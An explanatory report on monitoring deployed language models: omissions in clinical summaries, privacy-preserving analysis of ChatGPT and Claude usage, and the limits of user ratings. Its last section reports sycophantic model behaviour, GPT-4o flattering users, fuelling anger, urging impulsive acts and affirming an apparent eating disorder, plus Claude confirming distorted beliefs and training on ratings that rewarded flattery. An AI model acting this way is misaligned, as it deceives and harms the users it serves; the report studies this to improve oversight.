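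Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. They agreed on only about half of the omissions that either confirmed, even though both had the full notes. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because clinicians differ about what a summary needs.

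The clinicians may also have confirmed omissions too readily, since they reviewed only suspected omissions, with no decoys. But the tool may have missed some omissions, and checking for those would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission, more than the researchers could manage. If ChatEHR's summaries are similar to these, they probably contain more omissions than the 2.33 errors that Stanford counts. Checking a summary with the tool costs 3 to 13 cents, compared with 16 cents for the average ChatEHR query, so cost is not a strong reason to skip the check.

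The reader's time is a harder constraint, because a clinician who has to reread most of the record gains little from a summary. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores every sentence in the record for its importance and for whether the summary covers it, then sets thresholds so that the reader misses, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions. To meet that target on a set of hospital discharge summaries, the software had to highlight about 66% of the sentences in the record, or 236 per patient.

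### Monitoring an ability across all its uses

A hospital may use the same model for dozens of tasks and lack the staff to check each one. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they share and monitors each ability across all its uses. Older medical models learned one task from one group of patients, and hospitals expected them to get worse as the patients changed. A general language model isn't trained on a particular ward's patients, and Kellogg and colleagues expect many of its weaknesses to appear wherever staff rely on the same ability.

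The paper lists eight abilities: summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions and supporting decisions, simplifying, translating, retrieving documents, and guarding against unsafe output. A hospital would monitor these along nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics that need human labels | Automated metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Faithfulness to the input, factual correctness | Share of factual errors in a sample scored by experts | Judge model, medical knowledge benchmarks |
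| Reasoning | Logic, clinical soundness | Expert review | Judge model, reasoning benchmarks |
| Style | Clarity, readability, tone | Expert review | Readability scores, judge model |
| Sycophancy and refusal | Declining unsafe or uncertain requests | Expert review | Judge model, sycophancy benchmarks |
| Robustness and drift | Stability when prompts or data change | Expert review | Text overlap, input statistics, judge model |
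| Equity | Differences between patient groups or specialties | None listed | Spread of the other metrics across groups |
| User preference | Edit rate, acceptance rate, frequency of escalation | None listed | Edit distance, acceptance rate |
| Toxicity | Toxic or stigmatising language | Expert review | Judge model, toxicity and bias benchmarks |
| Process | Cost, energy, time | None listed | Tokens, cost, delay |

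To assess equity by comparing factual errors between specialties, a hospital may still need experts to label errors in each one. The list has no metric for missing information, although Kellogg and colleagues define summarising partly as preserving the relevant facts.

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate their proposed method with an imaginary hospital that uses a model to write summaries of hospital stays, notes of clinic visits and discharge instructions for patients. Each use occasionally leaves something out, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Combining reports from all three uses shows that the omissions happen when the input is very long, and one fix solves the problem for all of them. They report no trial of the method.

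The statistical argument for pooling is sound. Suppose experts review 400 outputs a month from each of the three uses and normally find a serious omission in 2% of them. The standard error, a measure of how much the observed rate varies by chance, is 0.7 percentage points. A rise to 3% in one use is less than 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With all 1,200 outputs pooled, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The same rise across all three uses is then about 2.5 standard errors, so an alarm set at two would probably catch it.

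But this works only if the uses get worse together. Suppose instead that the 1,200 outputs come from ten wards, 120 from each, and that the rate rises from 2% to 8% in one ward. The pooled rate would rise only to 2.6%, or 1.5 standard errors, and would probably not trigger the alarm. That ward would have about ten bad summaries in a month instead of the usual two or three. Separate alarms for each ward would catch this, but at the same threshold, at least one of ten unchanged wards would set off a false alarm in about 30% of months. A hospital would do better to combine a pooled alarm with stricter ones for each ward.

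User feedback on ChatEHR varies a lot between tasks. Ratings were positive 72.6% of the time for summaries of a patient's clinical history and 95.6% of the time for identifying barriers to discharge. Across all tasks, about two-thirds of ratings were positive. That is lower than for any of the five most common tasks, so the less common ones must do worse on average. These figures are rough because only about 5% of users give feedback. Still, a pooled score could fall because users asked for more history summaries, even if the model had not changed.

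The Stanford study doesn't break down its error rate for summaries by department, though omissions in particular could differ between them. Kahl and colleagues suggest that Epic's tool left out some facts because it used the same prompt everywhere, while emergency and primary care physicians look for different things.

### Whether clinicians notice the errors

Edit rate, the share of a draft's words that a clinician changes before signing it, requires no expert labels, so a hospital can measure it for every note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports edit rates from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where software listened to clinic visits and drafted the notes. In the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Physicians' average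 edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians also rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. The edit rate was a poor guide to these ratings. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, far more than most colleagues, yet they gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated. There were only three of these specialists, but it is plausible that clinicians edit good drafts heavily. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, an analysis of 200 encounters, found that clinicians correct facts but also add specialist detail, turn patients' phrases into medical terms and reorganise the text. The size of an edit also says little about its importance. In Ruth Hale's summary, correcting the length of the antibiotic course changes fewer words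 than moving the hay fever to the end.

A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they haven't read it properly. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that at least 13 of the 20 missed each error. If seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, at least four others edited it and left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore weak evidence that the clinician has checked it.

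Omissions are hard to notice even when people are looking for them. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that reviewers spotted 50.4% of omissions unaided and 60.3% when the software highlighted suspected ones. Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But correcting a transcript mostly means spotting wrong words on the page, which wouldn't help a reviewer find the lump in Ruth Hale's lung because the summary leaves it out.

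An acceptance rate means little unless the hospital states which messages it counted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. But the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Many unused drafts may have been good replies to messages that didn't need one.

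Shah and colleagues worry that users will check less as they get used to AI-written text, and they suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. A hospital could also have a second clinician review a random sample of unedited notes. If the physicians at Davis had not read those notes, the reviewer should find omissions in about 18% of them, the same rate as in the rated drafts. A much lower rate would suggest that the physicians had read the notes and left the good ones unedited.

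## Studying how people use ChatGPT and Claude without reading their chats

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have to find out what their users are asking, as Stanford does with ChatEHR, but on a far larger scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Staff could read only a tiny fraction of these, and many contain things that users wouldn't want a stranger to see. Both companies therefore have language models read the conversations, and their researchers see only totals or general descriptions.

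Operators can use this kind of analysis to find uses of their product that nobody planned for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for doing this, which found people having Claude run their tabletop role-playing games or interpret their dreams. Knowing which topics people raise also helps a company decide what to work on. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic explaining that, to make Claude less prone to refusing, it looked at the topics people raised and then hired people to write new training data on them, without using the conversations themselves.

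The same information shows where to test a safety filter. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group of similar conversations with how worrying Claude judged that group to be. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers raised false alarms over requests for help with a résumé and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

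Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts were used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the number of turns and a short summary of what the user wanted. Ordinary software can count the turns, but the summary requires a model, which is instructed to leave out private details.

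It then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The analyst picks the number of groups, *k*, which can be many thousands. The software starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

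Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. For each surviving group, Claude reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a description. A model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Claude arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and move to narrower ones.

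Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, a public collection. One of them goes through these stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| User's message | Asks for a caption for a short video on why local businesses should use video marketing |
| Summary | The user wants a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
| Group | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
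| Wider group | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
| Top level | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

The summary has already changed "video marketing" to "digital marketing". This is harmless here, but the later stages work from the summaries, so they can't recover anything the first stage omits or gets wrong.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first stage.

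### How well it worked

Reviewers at Anthropic read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. As with the clinical summaries, the main fault was omission. Summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the topics covered. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there.

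To test the whole pipeline, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it sorted them.

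The 94% is weaker evidence that Clio can discover topics than it seems, because the researchers gave it the 20 correct topics and had it sort its small groups into them. When Clio had to come up with its own top-level topics, it put many of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Each test conversation also came from a single topic, so the test set was probably tidier than real conversations.

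To test privacy, a model graded material from 5,000 real conversations by how easily someone could identify a person or small group from it. The model graded 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. About 10% of the raw conversations failed, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. However, if groups averaged 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 descriptions, and finding no failures in 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

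### Counting ChatGPT messages into fixed categories

Chatterji and colleagues did the reverse and wrote their categories first. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. They left out business accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they would be a serious gap for an operator looking for harm, since minors and banned users are among the people it would most want to know about.

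OpenAI's software stripped personal details from each message, and GPT-5-mini labelled it, with the previous ten messages as context. (A message that reads only "10 more" means nothing alone.) One prompt covered whether the message was likely to be part of someone's paid work. Another assigned it to one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming, which the researchers combined into seven topics. The five largest changed like this:

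| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health advice | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia, mostly images | 2% | just over 7% |

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, and a smaller part from new users with different ones. An operator needs to separate these two causes, because existing users may be responding to the product, while a change in the user base may have nothing to do with it.

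Technical help is an even better example of a misleading share. Its share of messages fell by more than half, but total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so the number of technical messages roughly doubled. The researchers also suggest that much programming had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT, which their sample doesn't cover.

A third prompt sorted messages by what the user wanted from ChatGPT. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything in 11%.

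These figures depend on the labels, and the evidence for the labels is thin. Nobody on the team read any real messages, so they compared the classifiers with human judgments on WildChat instead. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the method, this check used only 149 conversations, or about six for each of the 24 categories. People's agreement with one another on the topic had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the reviewer tried the prompts, a question about how to make an email look more professional was labeled as asking for advice, though the reviewer thought the user plainly wanted a better email.

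WildChat is also an unusual proxy for ordinary ChatGPT use. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found a large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A classifier could therefore be more or less accurate on ordinary messages than on WildChat. The large changes in the table are probably real, since the same classifier labelled both years and its pattern of errors would have had to change to produce them. But differences of a point or two between categories deserve little weight, because a sample of a million messages makes chance variation tiny without reducing the rate of labelling errors.

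### The figures for 2026

OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. In August, OpenAI called multimedia the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model in April. That share is only slightly above its July 2025 level, so if the two series are comparable, much of this year's growth was a recovery from a dip.

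Anthropic's (2026) June Economic Index report covers chats with Claude and sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Personal use made up about 35% of these on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Claude seems to get much more use for work than ChatGPT does, partly because Anthropic counts coursework separately, while OpenAI's prompt would put most of it under non-work. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

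For this report Anthropic sampled conversations every day, whereas its earlier reports each used a single week. The daily samples show how much usage can change with the date. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. *Learning curves*, the March report, covered 5 to 12 February, which coincided with the release of a new Claude model (Anthropic, 2026). Data from that week alone can't show whether a change in usage is a trend or just people trying out the new model.

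The tasks people use AI for most are not necessarily the ones that matter most to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7%. Scientists who answered a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

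### Discovered categories and fixed ones

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tried both methods on the same conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's paper. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Using OpenAI's categories gave results close to OpenAI's global ones, with practical guidance the largest category at 28.8%. Clustering each country's conversations separately showed much more local uses. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan (7.2%), current affairs came second in Nigeria (7.0%), and earning money online was in the top five in India and Pakistan.

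The paper somewhat overstates how much the fixed categories hide. OpenAI's 24 categories include translation and health, and they also show Pakistan leading in translation and Brazil in health. Those two patterns disappear only when someone combines the 24 categories into seven. Religion and online earning are better examples because none of the 24 categories matches them. A question about prayer and a question about a rash can both be classified as practical guidance, and the category counts then can't distinguish them.

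Clustering can suggest differences that aren't there. K-means produces as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the conversations fall into natural groups, and Tamkin and colleagues think that they mostly don't. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a religion theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but one of the Brazilian conversations they read came from someone who had pasted in a verse of scripture and was preparing for a religious role. With a different number of groups, Brazilian conversations about religion might have formed a group of their own.

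Fixed categories can also mislead when studies define them differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that "expressing" grew to about a fifth of conversations in every country, well above OpenAI's 11%. But OpenAI used the label only for messages that ask for nothing, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used it for sharing emotions, statements or reflections. One of them read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. One user, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. OpenAI's definition would put many of the messages containing those requests under asking or doing. The growth over time is better evidence than the level because it appeared within individual users. Among 449 people, the share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months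 and their last three.

Fixed categories are clearly better for following a trend, because a new clustering run can draw its groups differently and leave last month's group without a counterpart. Clustering is better for finding out what to count, so it makes sense to cluster occasionally and use the results to revise a fixed list. Anthropic has moved in this direction. *Economic primitives*, a January report (Anthropic, 2026), added set questions about each transcript, such as whether it was for work, and the June report sorts outputs into more than 30 fixed types while still using clusters for detail.

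### Privacy against detail

Labeling a message as one of 24 fixed types reveals very little, and nothing about the name, employer or illness in the message. Clio's descriptions are free text and can contain any detail, which makes them more useful but harder to make safe.

The protections also remove real information. Clio may drop groups about particular public figures or organisations, and it can't find rare events. If each group must contain at least 50 conversations and the sample is a million, Clio would miss any use rarer than 5 in 100,000. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

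For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company probably couldn't have removed the keyword operation with all the protections in place. But the privacy results above apply to its research on usage, not to its safety monitoring. Other protections are policies that a company can change. The 2024 Clio paper listed the absence of analysis by geography as a safeguard against misuse, but Anthropic's reports now compare countries.

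There is no proof that Clio's descriptions are safe, even with every protection on. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per group is a weak defence against someone who can open many accounts, because they could combine 49 invented chats with one real chat to make a group of 50. Researchers have begun testing such summaries for leaks in *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026).

Differential privacy offers a proof. Take two sets of conversations, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* is differentially private if, for any set of possible outputs *S*,

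P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and the guarantee holds however clever the attacker is.

Methods achieve this by adding random noise, which obscures detail. Suppose a company publishes the number of conversations about some illness, and each person can contribute only one. With ε = 1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly affects a count of 50. If one person can contribute up to 20 conversations, hiding that person takes 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 28. That would make a count of 50 unreliable but barely affect a count of 10,000. The company could instead keep only one conversation per person, but it would lose most of the data on what its heaviest users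 do.

*Urania* (2025) introduced the first system for summarising conversations with differential privacy. It groups conversations much as Clio does but outputs only keywords that several of them share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), which calls Clio's safeguards heuristic, adds noise to the totals before a language model puts them into words. The model receives only these protected totals, so it has no private details to leak. Tamkin and colleagues had judged formal guarantees difficult to apply to descriptions as rich as Clio's, and the newer systems don't really refute this, since they get their guarantee by releasing less. They also couldn't replace Anthropic's safety runs, which are meant to lead investigators to particular accounts.

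### Who decides what to publish

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that OpenAI and Anthropic choose the categories and release only summary statistics, which outsiders can't re-analyse. They can't, for example, divide a category differently if they suspect that it obscures something. The companies also have commercial reasons to be selective. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data, and that this puts pressure on companies not to release it.

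OpenAI has responded by publishing more details of its method. Chatterji and colleagues printed most of their prompts, though not the one for judging users' satisfaction, and released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages so others can check the classifiers. OpenAI also lets researchers download its aggregate data. Publishing this material makes the method easier to criticise, as the Thoughtful Technologist review shows, but OpenAI still chooses the questions.

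Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. In the spring of 2026, it let three outside groups design studies for Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were research labs at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Appendix*, 2026). Anthropic ran the tool, the groups analysed the results themselves, and Anthropic published the aggregate data. This largely addresses the complaint about who asks the questions, but outsiders still can't check the answers against the conversations, and Anthropic still decides who takes part.

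Donated histories do allow that check, because the researchers hold the conversations and can relabel them. But the samples are not representative. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a website for paid online tasks, two-thirds of their participants were men, and anyone who found their history too embarrassing to share could decline.

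## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of thumbs-up ratings

A company can count topics to learn what people use its chatbot for, but the counts don't show whether the answers help them. The obvious way to find out is to ask users, so ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI used ChatGPT's ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

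The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

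Sycophancy in a language model means excessive agreement or flattery. By OpenAI's own account, the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

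### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, which were probably one cause among several.

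Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts. The results were generally good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model thought that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the staff's unease.

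The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. The staff based their doubts on a different kind of evidence, so those doubts deserved more weight than OpenAI gave them.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82% in most conversations, but cuts it to 40% in the 2% where it does harm. The overall share still rises to about 81%.

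### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to comment on a model before its release. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The new grounds for blocking a release matter most, because in April OpenAI had been warned but had no rule requiring it to act.

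Both accounts came out too early to show whether the changes worked, and later outside evidence doesn't settle the question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

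According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, the GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, months before the faulty update. The researchers took the dilemmas for a later experiment from posts where this version had sided with the person in the wrong. Withdrawing the update therefore removed the worst of the flattery but probably not the underlying tendency. The 11 models also included GPT-5, which came out after the episode, but an average over several companies' models can't show whether OpenAI's had improved.

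### Who presses the buttons

Users rate only a small share of the output they see. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public AI reviewing tool voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it showed them, or 2.5%.

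A low response rate would be a minor problem if the rated answers were a random sample. With 750 such ratings, an operator could estimate a 10% failure rate to within about two percentage points. But people are more likely to rate some answers than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 10% are bad, and users accurately rate 0.5% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones.

| | Answers | Share that users rate | Ratings |
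|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 |
| Bad | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.75% | 750 |

Bad answers make up 300 of the 750 ratings, or 40%, four times their true share. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because a hundred million answers would give the same 40%.

If *b* is the true share of bad answers and users are *k* times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, the share of bad answers among the ratings is

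*s* = *kb* / (*kb* + 1 − *b*).

An operator who knows *k* can reverse this to get *b* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)), which gives the correct 10% when *k* is 6. But the operator usually has to guess *k*. With the same ratings, a guess of 3 would give 18% bad answers, and a guess of 12 would give about 5%.

The gap can be even larger in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a live system where only 34% of ratings were positive, although a statistical correction estimated that 83% of answers were satisfactory. The estimate comes from an earlier filing on the same method. If both figures are right, users were about nine times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

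Their method groups interactions by topic, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by their share of all traffic rather than their share of ratings. They tested it on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. The corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. The method was this accurate only when they gave it rough information about how often users rate good and bad answers. Without that information, the Bayesian versions they tried were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rate fit the same ratings equally well. An operator could measure the response rates by having people judge a random sample of answers, but that sample would already give the share of bad answers without the ratings.

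Raters aren't necessarily mostly unhappy, either. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive, compared with 59% for the reviewing tool. Rating a Claude conversation also sends its full text to Anthropic, which could put people off rating their most private ones.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of positive ratings for Claude rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, which may mean that the answers improved or that different people were rating them. In the example above, a new design that made the buttons easier to see might lead users to rate 1% of good answers instead of 0.5%. Bad answers would then fall from 40% of ratings to 25%, even though the chatbot was no better.

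### Approval of harmful answers

Even if everyone rated every answer, the ratings would measure whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers helped them. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They asked every participant to judge the quality of what they read, so the results don't depend on who chose to give feedback.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to the other version, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher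 in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply.

Cheng and colleagues did not compare against a neutral version, because their participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The result therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that tells them they are wrong. The harm is also less certain in the live chats than in the imagined dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas where Reddit users had agreed that the person was at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. Still, the critical version had the same effect in both settings, and a company that chose its model by these quality ratings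 would have chosen the flattering one every time.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary use. They used Clio, the tool described in the previous section, to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement, and they sorted these into three kinds:

- distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms that a user's relatives are conspiring against them
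- distorted value judgements, as when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person
- distorted actions, as when Claude scripts someone's messages to a romantic interest and the person sends them unchanged

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These are rates of potential harm, because a single conversation seldom reveals what the user did next. They are also approximate. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it on every case except the severe ones.

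The rated conversations were a separate set, from October 2024 to November 2025. For all three kinds of potential harm, conversations where the potential was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the 79.8% average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so it isn't fully explained by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than ones about code. They couldn't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

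Ratings were below average in conversations with signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values. Some users said that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The low ratings are weaker evidence that users changed their minds than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. However, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false, so an operator can't rely on ratings to detect harm that users haven't noticed.

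### What ratings are good for

Explicit feedback can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but users identified it over a weekend. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called it "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Because a thumbs-down doesn't show what is wrong, written complaints were especially useful, as they later were for Claude's quality faults.

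But users complain only about problems they notice. After the April update, GPT-4o was so effusive that people noticed and mocked it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a slightly subtler update might have drawn far fewer complaints.

Ratings are most dependable for finding cases to inspect, because the raters don't have to be typical. In the worked example, all 300 answers with a thumbs-down are bad, while 300 random answers would contain about 30 bad ones. The reviewing tool's team sorted the downvoted comments and found that 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. Another 6% came from errors in reading the document, which a better model might not fix.

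Even so, the 300 thumbs-downs cover only 3% of the bad answers and leave out any bad answers that users liked. A reviewer should therefore also read some unrated answers and some with a thumbs-up, particularly on personal subjects. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

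Ratings can also help compare two versions of a model, if the operator assigns users to them at random and shows both groups the same buttons. The two groups should then be equally likely to rate answers, unless the new version changes who chooses to rate. Counting thumbs-downs per 100,000 answers is safer than comparing the share of positive ratings. When users in the example doubled their ratings of good answers, the share of negative ratings fell by 15 points, but the number of thumbs-downs stayed at 300.

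Small trials produce very few ratings to compare. With 10,000 answers per version and the same rating habits, each version would get about 30 thumbs-downs, and the new one would need around 45 for the difference to clearly exceed chance. Behavioural signals, such as whether users keep a suggested edit, are far more plentiful. Neither kind of signal would show that a version was worse for the people who preferred it.

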